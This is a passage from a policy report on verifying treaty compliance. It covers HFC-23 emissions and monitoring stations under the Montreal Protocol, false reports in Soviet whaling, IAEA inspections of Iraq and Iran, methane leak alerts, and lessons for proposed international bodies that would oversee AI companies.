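So the most likely explanation is that HCFC-22 plants emit much more than governments report, either because incinerators are switched off or because the accounting is bad, and that other sources add smaller amounts. Measurements from stations hundreds of kilometres away cannot show which of the two causes is responsible. TEAP questioned whether the parties' data are complete. The committee that drafted its report included an official of China's environment ministry and employees of several chemical companies,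 so its doubt is hard to dismiss as an outsider's accusation.

### Three years of decisions

In 2023 the parties asked both panels to study the gap, and they received the first reports in 2024. At that year's meeting in Bangkok, a US delegate, also speaking for Canada, proposed that countries whose reports differed substantially from measurements act to reduce the difference. China's delegate replied that the matter needed more research and technical capacity. The parties agreed to encourage voluntary sharing of monitoring data and invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain how they calculate their emissions. Five parties sent information that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2025) could use: China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States.

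In Nairobi in November 2025, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed another round of reports. The United States was not among the sponsors this time. Some delegates asked what the parties would gain by requesting the same studies again, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). One delegation then proposed asking the panels for more detail on the discrepancy "in Eastern China that began around 2015". Scientists had already published that finding, and the panel's own report contained it. Delegates still argued for two days over whether a decision could name a particular region, and they removed the words on the Friday. They also deleted a proposal to urge the Multilateral Fund to pay for cutting HFC-23 emissions in developing countries.

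The decision they adopted asked the panels for an update and invited parties to examine their own emissions. Its preamble, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, recognizes "with appreciation the concerted efforts taken by parties" since the Kigali Amendment took effect. Only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information in response.

The parties met again in November 2026 in Kigali, where they had adopted the duty ten years earlier. The Ozone Secretariat announced that they had encouraged voluntary sharing of emissions data derived from atmospheric measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. They had already agreed on voluntary sharing in 2024. They could not agree on new monitoring stations, which might have shown where the unlocated emissions come from.

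### Why CFC-11 fell and HFC-23 did not follow

The evidence about the two gases is similar, and so was the diplomacy, since the parties named no country in either case. The main difference is that China's domestic response to the CFC-11 findings included nationwide inspections. For HFC-23, its environment ministry told producers in September 2021 to follow the Kigali Amendment but set no emission standard or penalty.

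The wording of the two rules probably explains part of this. A secret CFC-11 factory of any size was illegal, but HCFC-22 plants are legal, and so is some release of HFC-23. A measurement of 5,600 tonnes can show that China's report is incomplete, but not that China failed to do what was "practicable", because there is no agreed definition of that word. Seki said that the Secretariat takes reported destruction at face value and had no non-compliance cases under investigation. If the parties adopted the Fund's limit of 0.1 per cent for everyone, plants worldwide would have been allowed to emit about 1,200 tonnes in 2023, and the measurements could be compared with that figure.

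The likely offenders also differ from those in the CFC-11 case, which were small, hidden workshops. China's HCFC-22 comes from about two dozen known plants that supply a large legal industry. These plants are easy to find but harder to confront, and no campaigner or reporter seems to have obtained admissions from them like those of the foam makers. An inspector can test a foam maker's drum for CFC-11 in one visit, but an incinerator that is running on the day of a visit may be off the following week, so only continuous measurement at the plant would show whether it consistently destroys its HFC-23.

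Measured HFC-23 emissions fell for a time, but the decline stopped after 2021. Most of the global decline came from eastern China, where emissions dropped from 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 6,000 in 2020 and 4,600 in 2021. Publicity may have helped, but the Kigali duty is very unlikely to have caused the first and largest drop, because it did not bind China until September 2021.

In January 2024 China's environment ministry published draft rules that would require plants to destroy 99.99 per cent of their HFC-23 and would set out how they must measure it. The rules had still not taken effect in May 2025. Hu, who had worked on the rules, did not know why, but said the companies were still complaining.

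## Attempts to build monitoring into the treaty, 2019 to 2026

The Montreal Protocol has no measuring stations of its own, so it was outsiders who found the CFC-11 emissions, as the US delegate complained in 2018. In 2019 the parties asked their scientific panel to identify where the world lacked monitoring. Since then the parties have chosen regions, studied sites and set money aside, but none of the planned stations has opened.

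The CFC-11 case also started a wider debate about how the treaty checks compliance. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024), an essay on strengthening the treaty, describes a 2023 workshop whose participants wanted to close the gaps in monitoring. They also recommended stricter reporting, better licensing of imports and exports, and independent verification of traders. The parties have negotiated monitoring and licensing separately, and both sets of talks stalled in November 2026.

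### The regions without stations

Scientists can trace a gas to a region only if somebody measures the air often and not too far downwind. They can trace HFC-23 to eastern China, the Koreas, western Japan, north-western Europe and Australia. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Seventh* (2025), the regional estimates for 2023 add up to 6,100 tonnes, or 43 ± 10 per cent of world emissions, and nobody can yet assign the rest to a region.

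The advisory committee of the Vienna Convention's research fund identified ten possible sites in five priority regions. By July 2026 three governments had told the Secretariat that they were interested in hosting a station, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026):

| Priority region | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Southern Asia | Trial sampling in Bangladesh had ended; no government had formally expressed interest |
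| South-East Asia | Viet Nam interested |
| Southern Africa | South Africa interested |
| Central South America | Brazil interested |
| Middle East | No government had formally expressed interest |

Stations in all five regions would still leave gaps. Russia and Mexico both make HCFC-22 and lie outside those regions, although Mexico's delegate said her country had infrastructure the network could use. Kenya's delegate wanted the parties to upgrade existing sites such as the one in East Africa, and Canada's delegate asked what would happen to the remaining gaps.

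Better coverage would also help with other gases. The experts who advise the parties on fire suppression said more accurate regional monitoring would let them pinpoint sources of halon emissions.

### A trial on Bhola Island

The European Union paid for a trial that began in 2022 on Bhola Island in Bangladesh. The project team worked with the University of Dhaka to collect air in flasks, and the University of Bristol in England analysed the samples until June 2025.

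Most of the lessons were practical. A site needs a tower at least 30 metres high, reliable electricity, an internet connection, a road, security, and a way to get flasks through customs. It also needs local scientists who want to do the work. All stations must use a common calibration scale, because otherwise differences between sites' measurements might come only from their instruments.

Experts on the advisory committee then suggested building each new station in four steps:

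1. Modellers simulate the winds around a proposed site to check whether measurements there could reveal the region's emissions.
2. Local staff take two samples a week for six months to test the site and the transport of flasks.
3. They take a sample every other day for about two years, or roughly 200 a year.
4. If the results are good enough, the station changes to daily flasks (about 440 samples a year) or to an automatic instrument that samples the air every two hours (about 4,400 a year).

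This is a sensible precaution against putting an expensive instrument in the wrong place. It also means a new station would not normally deliver frequent measurements until its third year.

### What a station costs

The Secretariat's estimates for the first five years, including the trial sampling, are:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One automatic station | $1.08 million | $2.44 million |
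| One daily flask station | $0.55 million | $1.43 million |
| Network of two automatic and three flask stations | $5.2 million | $12.5 million |
| Network of four automatic and six flask stations | $10.4 million | $25.1 million |

The network figures include management, overheads and a reserve for unforeseen costs. An automatic station costs more to build than a flask station but much less per sample. On the low estimates, it costs $114,000 a year to run, compared with $92,500 for a flask station, but takes ten times as many samples, so each sample costs about $26 instead of $210.

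Averaged over the five years, one automatic station would cost between $216,000 and $487,000 a year, or 4 to 8 per cent of the Secretariat's approved budget for 2026. The ten-station network would cost between 35 and 85 per cent of the Secretariat's yearly budget. The Secretariat could not easily absorb the cost of even one station. The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposed budget for 2026 of the Trust Fund for the Montreal Protocol* (2025) lists only staff time for reviewing the parties' data, and only staff time and travel for compliance work.

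The Multilateral Fund could afford the network much more easily. Even at the high estimate, the ten stations would cost about $5 million a year, roughly 2 per cent of the Fund's average yearly budget for 2027 to 2029. That budget includes money left over from earlier years, and the stations would take about 4 per cent of the new contributions alone. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle only if the parties insist on paying for monitoring from the Secretariat's budget.

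Sharing a tower or laboratory with another programme could reduce a station's cost by 20 to 30 per cent or more. The Secretariat has asked about using sites in the monitoring system for nuclear tests, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when it is complete. Many of those stations already have masts, secure buildings and backup power. But individual states own them, and the organization that coordinates them would have to do a legal review before anyone could share a site.

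### Who agreed to pay

In 2024 the parties allocated $400,000 from the treaty's cash balance to assess possible sites in 2025. By late September 2025 the Secretariat had spent $60,000 of it, so a shortage of money probably did not cause that year's delay.

The parties allowed up to $100,000 for 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegates negotiated over the decision from Tuesday to Friday night. They could not agree on how to describe the involvement of "interested Parties", and when time ran out they deleted the whole preamble. The final text lets the Secretariat continue studying sites in consultation with the countries concerned and with their "voluntary participation".

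In July 2025 the European Union announced a larger sum, €4.5 million (about $5.2 million), which the Secretariat planned to use for sampling at three sites. The Secretariat assumed in its plan that approval would come in the first half of 2026, but in July 2026 the EU's delegate was still hoping for it by the end of the year.

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee made the largest commitment in June 2026, when it set aside $9,250,000 for three pilot projects in developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) reproduces the decision's text. The committee added $1,800,000 to run three other stations that the Vienna Convention's research fund is to set up. Together, the amounts equal 1.6 per cent of the $695 million that the parties later agreed for the Multilateral Fund.

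None of this will produce data soon. The committee wants requests for preparatory funding at its 102nd meeting, which should fall in mid-2028 if the committee keeps meeting twice a year. Under the Secretariat's 2025 outline, the Fund's stations would open in late 2030 or 2031, about 13 years after the first paper on the unexpected CFC-11 emissions.

### Why the parties reached no decision in November 2026

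At the Kigali meeting, delegates discussed where to put new stations and who would govern them, pay for them, share their data and bear liability. The Ozone Secretariat reported that delegates adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. The Fund had already set aside money for pilot projects and approved guidelines for them, so governments can presumably still apply, but it had not yet approved any project.

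The talks in Bangkok four months earlier suggest what divided the parties. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations were voluntary, at the host country's full discretion, and would not be used for policing or enforcement. By contrast, the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) says that monitoring helps to detect unexpected emissions and to hold everyone under the Protocol accountable. A government that agreed to host a station for research might well hesitate if other parties expected to use the results against it.

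Iran's delegate asked whether neighbouring countries within range of a station would also have to agree to it. Such a requirement would give a veto to the countries whose emissions the station was most likely to detect. If the parties had applied it to South Korea's Gosan station, China could have blocked the measurements that traced the CFC-11 to its eastern provinces.

Data-sharing is difficult for a similar reason, since a host government may have to publish evidence that its own reports are wrong. The Fund requires the government to promise in writing that the station's data will be open, and its draft agreement requires the government to return the equipment if the station closes or stops making data available. These are good conditions, because data that a host could withhold would be little better than another national report.

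Hosts also have reasonable worries about money. The Fund will pay running costs for up to five years, but its committee has not decided what happens after that, so a poor country could be left with an instrument that costs up to $287,000 a year to run. Brazil's delegate, whose country wants a station, asked for long-term financial viability, and China's asked for "sustained and predictable funding". A host would also want to know what liability it was accepting, which might cover anything from damaged equipment to a false accusation based on a faulty reading.

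### The talks on licensing and illegal trade

The parties were also trying to improve the reports themselves. In Bangkok, the African Group proposed common procedures for detecting illegal shipments and handling seizures, and wanted the Secretariat to explore open-source licensing software. Canada, Australia, the EU, Norway and Switzerland also proposed closing loopholes in licensing by having countries check imports and exports more systematically and track goods that pass through free trade zones.

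Many developing countries, including China and India, agreed that licensing mattered but wanted any new measures to be voluntary, because more reporting would burden small offices. India's delegate also objected that publicly naming countries that were not in compliance could seem punitive. The parties' yearly decision on data reporting already names countries that have failed to report. Delegates were reluctant to merge the two proposals, and the Kigali meeting ended without agreement on either.

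Better licensing would catch some violations that air measurements would miss, such as a few tonnes of refrigerant smuggled across a border. It would have helped much less with the CFC-11, because much of it went from hidden factories to foam makers in the same country and never needed an import or export licence. It also would not measure HFC-23 escaping from a chemical plant. Even with a successful agreement on licensing, the parties would still have depended on atmospheric monitoring for these two cases, which have troubled them most.

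### Who pays the outside networks

The scientists who found the CFC-11 emissions worked outside the treaty, but governments paid for their instruments. NOAA's monitoring network and AGAGE both depend heavily on the US federal budget, because NOAA is a US government agency and NASA has been the main funder of AGAGE.

In July 2025 the Natural Resources Defense Council warned the parties that looming staff and budget cuts at both agencies could harm atmospheric monitoring, IISD reported. Several parties cautioned against relying on "just one country to do the heavy lifting". The risk recurs with every US budget. If either network shrank, scientists would be less able to check one against the other, and they could not go back later to measure air that had not been sampled.

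Other governments could reduce this dependence. AGAGE's host countries already help pay for their own stations, and China is setting up a large monitoring station and a calibration facility. Chinese measurements would be especially valuable for HFC-23 if foreign scientists could use the raw data and compare the calibration with their own. Without that access, they could not check China's estimates of its own emissions.

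### Should the treaty run its own stations?

The case for treaty-run monitoring is that it would be steadier and its results harder for governments to reject. In a paper on using the Multilateral Fund for this purpose, the Ozone Secretariat lists predictable, sustainable funding and a sense of ownership in the host government among the advantages. It says the Fund's regular reporting would give confidence in how the stations operate. The treaty could also put stations where they are needed, whereas Gosan happened to be in the right place to detect CFC-11 emissions.

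The promised steady funding is doubtful so far, given the five-year limit on running costs. The treaty's own finances are also weak. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) shows a cash balance of $4.7 million at the end of 2025 and projects between $3.4 million and $3.9 million at the end of 2026. The Secretariat warned in Bangkok that on current trends the balance would fall below the required reserve by 2031, about when the Fund's stations are due to open.

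Acceptance may also matter less than its supporters hope. China disputed the first regional study of CFC-11 partly because there were so few stations, and more stations would weaken that objection. But in the HFC-23 case, the treaty's own panels have confirmed the gap between reported and measured emissions, and the parties have still not closed it.

The main argument for independent monitoring is that no party can easily block it. NOAA and AGAGE did not need the agreement of 198 parties to start measuring or to publish. In the treaty talks, a few reluctant governments have delayed decisions for years, and the countries that most need monitoring may be the least willing to host a station. India, for which scientists have no recent HFC-23 estimate, had not offered a site by July 2026.

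The Fund's planned pilot projects would combine the two approaches, and they are probably the best arrangement available. The treaty would fund the station, a local institution would run it, and scientists anywhere could use the data to estimate emissions without asking a party's permission. The host government could still shut the station down. Under the draft agreement, it would then have to return the equipment and could lose the rest of its funding, but a government with large emissions to hide might accept those consequences.

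## False or missing reports in whaling, nuclear and methane agreements

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists could detect a violation from thousands of kilometres away, but few violations leave evidence like that. Governments have also sent false or incomplete reports about whaling, nuclear material and methane. Those who exposed the errors included Soviet biologists, an Iranian exile group and satellite analysts.

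### Soviet whaling, 1948 to 1993

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. Through the International Whaling Commission (IWC), its members agreed on catch limits, seasons and minimum whale lengths, and protected some species completely. Whalers had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed to a statistics bureau, but for more than two decades no international observers sailed with the fleets to check their reports.

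The Soviet Union signed the convention and began falsifying its reports in 1948. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of their reports. The two biologists worked from once-secret industry records and interviews with former whalers. The errors varied enormously between species:

| Soviet catch | Reported | Actual |
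|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm whales, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whales, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Right whales, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Sei whales, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

Soviet fleets reported one in 18 of the humpbacks they killed in the Antarctic. In the North Pacific, they reported more fin and sei whales than they caught, partly to camouflage their catches of protected species, according to *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*. Anyone who checked only the total would have underestimated the deception, because the false catches offset some of the unreported ones.

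The false figures also led the IWC to make a harmful rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported many males instead. The other members concluded that whalers were killing too many males, so they lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

In Soviet whaling the state itself cheated, whereas the known culprits in the CFC-11 case were small private firms. Planners in Moscow set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and crews that met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets and kept honest records. On one fleet in 1966, they recorded a catch of 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them taken illegally. When inspectors on the same fleet imposed penalties two years later, the ministry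 told them to help meet the target.

Other countries had many clues that Soviet catch reports were false. Whalers saw Soviet ships hunting out of season. Three scientists who assessed Antarctic stocks for the IWC noticed that every other fleet was catching fewer whales for the same effort, while the Soviet figures followed no pattern, so the scientists ignored most of the Soviet data. Humpbacks off eastern Australia and New Zealand disappeared so quickly in the early 1960s that the shore stations there closed. Soviet fleets also returned two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, and reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale.

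Nobody raised these suspicions formally at the IWC. Its members had a procedure for reporting their own infractions but not another country's, and Norway feared that the Soviet Union would leave if anyone accused it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can complain about one another, yet none seems to have done so over CFC-11, so the lack of a procedure was probably not the main reason the IWC's members stayed silent.

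In 1954 Norway proposed placing international observers on whaling ships, but they did not begin work until 1972. Meanwhile, Soviet delegates said that observers on their ships should come only from communist countries, and later that members must renegotiate national quotas before observers could start. The delegates had good reason to stall, since a secret Soviet report in 1961 put the illegal share of the Antarctic catch at 60 per cent and predicted that observers would end the illegal whaling.

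Large-scale illegal whaling stopped in 1972, two decades before the public learned about it. Some cheating continued because Soviet and Japanese fleets carried each other's observers. At least some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal catches, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

In November 1993 Alexei Yablokov, science adviser to the Russian president, disclosed the falsification at a conference in Texas. Four Soviet biologists had preserved the true records. The journal Science reported that one of them, Dimitri Tormosov, had removed nearly 60,000 pages from his laboratory one at a time and hidden them in his potato cellar. The disclosure came 45 years after the first false report and six years after the last Soviet whaling, too late to protect any whales from the Soviet fleets. It did allow the IWC to correct the catch history that scientists use to assess whale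 populations.

### Iraq and the limits of counting declared material

Nuclear inspectors have far more power than the whaling bureau or the Ozone Secretariat. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check the declarations on site. They use a calculation much like a shop's stocktaking:

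- material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a state starts the year with 40 kg of uranium fuel, imports 10 kg and ships out 5 kg. If inspectors find 45 kg at the end of the year, the accounts balance. They would still balance if a secret plant held another 20 kg, because the state never reported that material.

For years, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the fuel that Iraq had declared. From the early 1980s, Iraqi scientists were also secretly working to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

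After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear-weapons work and let the IAEA inspect anywhere in Iraq. Iraq's first declarations did not mention enrichment. A defector and US intelligence pointed the inspectors towards equipment that used huge magnets to enrich uranium. In late June, the inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July, Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment. It had made very little enriched uranium, but the programme employed thousands of people and cost billions of dollars.

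In four years of unusually wide access, the inspectors did not discover that Iraq had started a rush project in 1990 to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel. Iraq admitted this and handed over a huge cache of documents after Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

### How the IAEA began to use outside evidence

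In 1992 the IAEA's governing board affirmed that the agency could demand "special inspections" of undeclared sites and rely on information from other governments in doing so. The agency invoked this authority almost immediately against North Korea, which had declared that it had separated plutonium only once. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times, and US officials supplied satellite images of two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste. When the IAEA asked to inspect the sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

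The IAEA also adopted environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles of dust. About 0.7 per cent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, so a particle with a much higher share must have come from enrichment. Such particles can remain even after a thorough cleaning.

In 1997 the board approved a model for an additional protocol, which states can choose to accept. Those that do must declare much more, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of key equipment, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. IAEA analysts also compare declarations with trade data, scientific papers, news reports and commercial satellite images.

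Iran had not accepted the additional protocol by August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about two undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz as a fuel plant. That December, a private research institute in Washington used commercial satellite images to argue that the plant was probably for enrichment. The exiles may have been the first to publish the information, but Western intelligence services had reportedly been watching the sites already.

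The IAEA's director visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw an enrichment plant under construction. Iran had a legal defence for not declaring the plant, because its agreement did not require design details until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. That defence did not cover 1.8 tonnes of uranium that Iran had imported from China in 1991 and never reported.

Sampling then exposed Iran's false claim that it had never tested its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with nuclear material. In August 2003 inspectors took samples at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had extensively renovated, and found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted in October that it had carried out such tests there. It blamed the most highly enriched particles on second-hand parts from abroad, and samples that the IAEA later obtained from Pakistan largely supported that explanation.

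By then Iran's centrifuge programme was about 18 years old. Iran allowed wider inspections from late 2003 but ended them in 2006, after the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. Rival states kept supplying leads. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. IAEA inspectors sampled the warehouse in early 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain.

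A rival's evidence can also be false. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. IAEA staff soon established that they were forgeries, and the director told the Security Council in March. The finding did not prevent the invasion of Iraq two weeks later, but the case is a strong argument for giving a treaty body its own experts, who can clear a state of a false accusation as well as confirm a true one.

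### Methane: thousands of alerts and few answers

Governments report their yearly methane emissions under the UN climate agreements. Most of these reports rely on bottom-up estimates, which multiply the amount of equipment, fuel or livestock by standard emission rates. These estimates may miss months of leakage from a broken valve. They have historically been too low, according to OGN News. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) notes that satellite data suggest some countries miscount their emissions.

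UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory set up the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) to tell governments and companies about large leaks. The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide by the International Energy Agency, describes the process:

1. Some satellites scan wide areas for raised methane levels or for plumes of more than 10 tonnes an hour.
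2. Others, with pixels about 30 metres across, narrow the source down, sometimes to a single facility.
3. Software flags possible plumes, and at least two experts check each one against cloud, wind and earlier images.
4. Analysts match the plume to a facility and its likely operator, and usually send the alert between one and seven days after the satellite passed.
5. After 30 days the Observatory publishes the emissions and whatever data on the source are not confidential.

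Satellites detected nearly 5 million tonnes of methane from very large oil and gas leaks in 2024, although clouds, snow, mountains and open sea make detection harder. That figure does not measure the error in national reports, because governments may have counted some of these emissions and the satellites miss many smaller leaks.

UNEP (2026) announced in June that MARS had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries and that 13 per cent had received a response. The response rate was 12 per cent in 2025. *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (Global Issues, 2025) gives an earlier rate of 1 per cent. UNEP wants countries to respond to 80 per cent of alerts by 2030, and only ten countries have reached that rate so far.

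A response means only that someone investigated and sent information back. By November 2026 the Observatory had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). One alert led to the repair of a decades-long leak in Algeria.

There were far fewer repairs than alerts, but an alert does not prove that anyone broke a rule. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reported that most plumes seemed to come from short events that regulators permit, such as planned maintenance or emergency releases. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because it relies on what operators and governments told the Observatory about some 170 of more than 1,500 sources, and those with something to hide were probably less likely to answer.

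Countries with an official contact for the alerts respond for nearly a third of sources, compared with 2 per cent in countries without one. Appointing a contact probably helps, because otherwise the alert goes to the country's representative at UNEP, who may not forward it. But governments that appoint one may already have been more willing to act. The IEA therefore also recommends giving officials the legal power to make operators reply and repair leaks.

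Few governments seem keen to use such powers. Carbon Mapper, a non-profit with its own satellite programme, sent 460 notices to US operators in 2026 and heard back from about half (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026, *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*). Its chief executive said states differ in their penalties and incentives, and many lack staff. In October 2026 President Trump announced the end of his predecessor's methane rules, and the European Parliament voted to postpone the EU's rules by three years.

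### Which outsiders find what

In every case here, including CFC-11, outsiders supplied important evidence that the official reports lacked. They found the CFC-11 violation unusually quickly and needed unusually little help from insiders or spies.

| Case | Time before exposure | Main outside evidence | What the international body could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 45 years | Biologists' hidden records | Correct its catch history |
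| Iraq's enrichment | About 9 years | Defectors and US intelligence | Inspect anywhere, after a war |
| Iran's enrichment | About 17 years | Exile group, satellite images and foreign intelligence | Request access and take samples |
| CFC-11 | About 5 years | Air measurements | Ask parties for information |
| Methane leaks | Days to decades | Satellites | Send and publish alerts |

Insiders can reveal what instruments cannot detect, such as true catch records or plans not yet carried out. But they usually speak only after they have fled or the government has fallen, and Tormosov's records would have been far more useful in 1965. Intelligence agencies may know much sooner, but they choose what to share and when, and their governments have their own interests. Instruments do not depend on anyone's courage or goodwill, but they can detect only physical traces, and a methane plume does not show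 whether the operator had a permit.

The outcome depended heavily on whether anyone could follow up. The IWC had evidence from tags, collapsing whale stocks and catch data that made no sense, but it could neither board a ship nor demand an explanation. The IAEA followed up a press conference with site visits and samples, and had an admission in little more than a year. MARS has better evidence than either of them had, but it gets no answer to most of its alerts.

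The IAEA has had less success when states refuse access. Iraq opened its sites only because it had lost a war, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and Iran has repeatedly restricted inspections. Legal powers help inspectors follow up a lead if the government cooperates, and make it obvious if the government refuses.

### The violations nobody found

All of these cases are known because somebody exposed them, which makes it easy to overestimate how often outsiders catch violators. Suppose 40 states seriously violate a treaty, and outsiders expose eight of them, the treaty body finds two, and nobody finds the other 30. A historian who studied the ten known cases would conclude that outsiders catch 80 per cent of violators, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

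Whaling offers evidence that such hidden cases exist. Ivashchenko said in PBS's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* that people had long suspected Japan's factory fleets of falsifying their catch reports too, but nobody could show it. In 2015, she and Clapham proved it by comparing the lengths of sperm whales in Japan's reports with those in the secret Soviet records. Soviet fleets had hunted the same species in the North Pacific at the same time, so their true measurements showed what sizes Japanese whalers should have been catching. Without the Soviet archive, Japan's reports from the 1960s might still look acceptable.

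The famous cases may also understate what treaty bodies achieve. When a secretariat notices an odd figure and a government quietly corrects it, the episode rarely becomes well known. Inspections may also deter cheating, as the Soviet whalers' fear of observers suggests. Nobody can therefore estimate from the famous cases what share of violations either outsiders or official checks catch.

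## What an international AI body would be told, and by whom

Proposals for an international AI body differ mainly in who would check on the companies. In some, the body would rely on facts gathered by national regulators, much as the Ozone Secretariat relies on governments. In others, it would send its own inspectors, as the IAEA does. Scholars have also looked to aviation, climate science, particle physics and banking for models, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), and some expect several overlapping institutions instead of one.

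### Certifying states instead of inspecting companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out in detail how a body could rely on national regulators. Their International AI Organization would certify states, and the states would license companies. To qualify, a state would have to require licences for:

- models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the processing power that goes into training or running AI (their example is 10²⁴ operations), with details of the data, methods and hardware submitted in advance
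- companies that train such models, which would have to show good security and a record of compliance
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialized chips, whose operators would account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone training an advanced model

The organization would judge states roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. That UN agency audits how well each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator separately assesses countries against the same standards, and if a country fails, it can ban that country's airlines. Auditors from the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, also check whether a country's rules work in practice. All of this exceeds the Ozone Secretariat's powers.

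An audit of a regulator can miss whatever the regulator misses. An auditor of China's ozone officials in 2016 would have found an orderly system of permits and inspections, but probably not the workshops making CFC-11.

States would enforce the standards by refusing goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The Montreal Protocol similarly bars its parties from trading controlled substances with states outside the treaty. A customs officer can test a drum for CFC-11, but no test will show whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Withholding chips looks much more practical than refusing goods made with uncertified AI.

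They also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that each state would write them into its own law. Punishing a violator would then be the default, and states would have to act to prevent it. This is a clever answer to the usual reluctance to punish, but somebody would first have to withdraw the certificate of a country such as the United States or China, and the ozone treaty's parties were unwilling even to name China in a decision.

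### The case for inspectors, and who would have to admit them

Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA, once compared its work to lift inspection, saying that few passengers would be reassured by a sign that the building's owner had inspected the lift. Trager and colleagues quote the remark to support having their proposed organization monitor companies for governments that ask it to. They expect small states to want this service because those states could not afford their own experts. The states with the leading companies would probably do their own monitoring.

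Trager and colleagues give several reasons for not sending international inspectors everywhere. Inspectors who examined the most advanced systems would learn trade secrets, which they might leak or hackers might steal. Referring violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, is slow and political. And under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons.

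That last point is probably the most serious obstacle. The nuclear powers had an obvious interest in inspections that fell mainly on other countries. An AI inspectorate would be little use unless the leading countries let it into their own companies, and each might suspect its rivals wanted inspections to copy the technology.

Other authors thought the danger justified asking. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which rely on international inspectors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already expressed support for an AI body like the IAEA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes a middle position, recommending audits above a compute threshold, overseen by a network of national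 AI safety institutes.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international body do all the most advanced AI research, with a moratorium everywhere else. The body would not need reports on its own work. But every state would in effect be reporting that nobody on its territory was training such advanced models, much as the ozone treaty's parties did about CFC-11 in 2013. A secret project would also be more tempting if everyone else had stopped.

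### The Montreal Protocol as a model for AI

The proposal for the consortium cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, because under it the world moved from CFCs to safer HFCs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the treaty's success to clear scientific agreement about the risk, the availability of substitutes, and financial help that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It suggests that joint research on AI safety and payments to countries that lose out could serve the same purposes.

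The same work also contains the main objections. AI develops faster, involves a wider variety of actors, and gives an immediate advantage to whoever is ahead. The lack of substitutes seems at least as serious. A refrigerator maker could give up CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but a company that gave up its most capable model would have nothing equivalent to sell.

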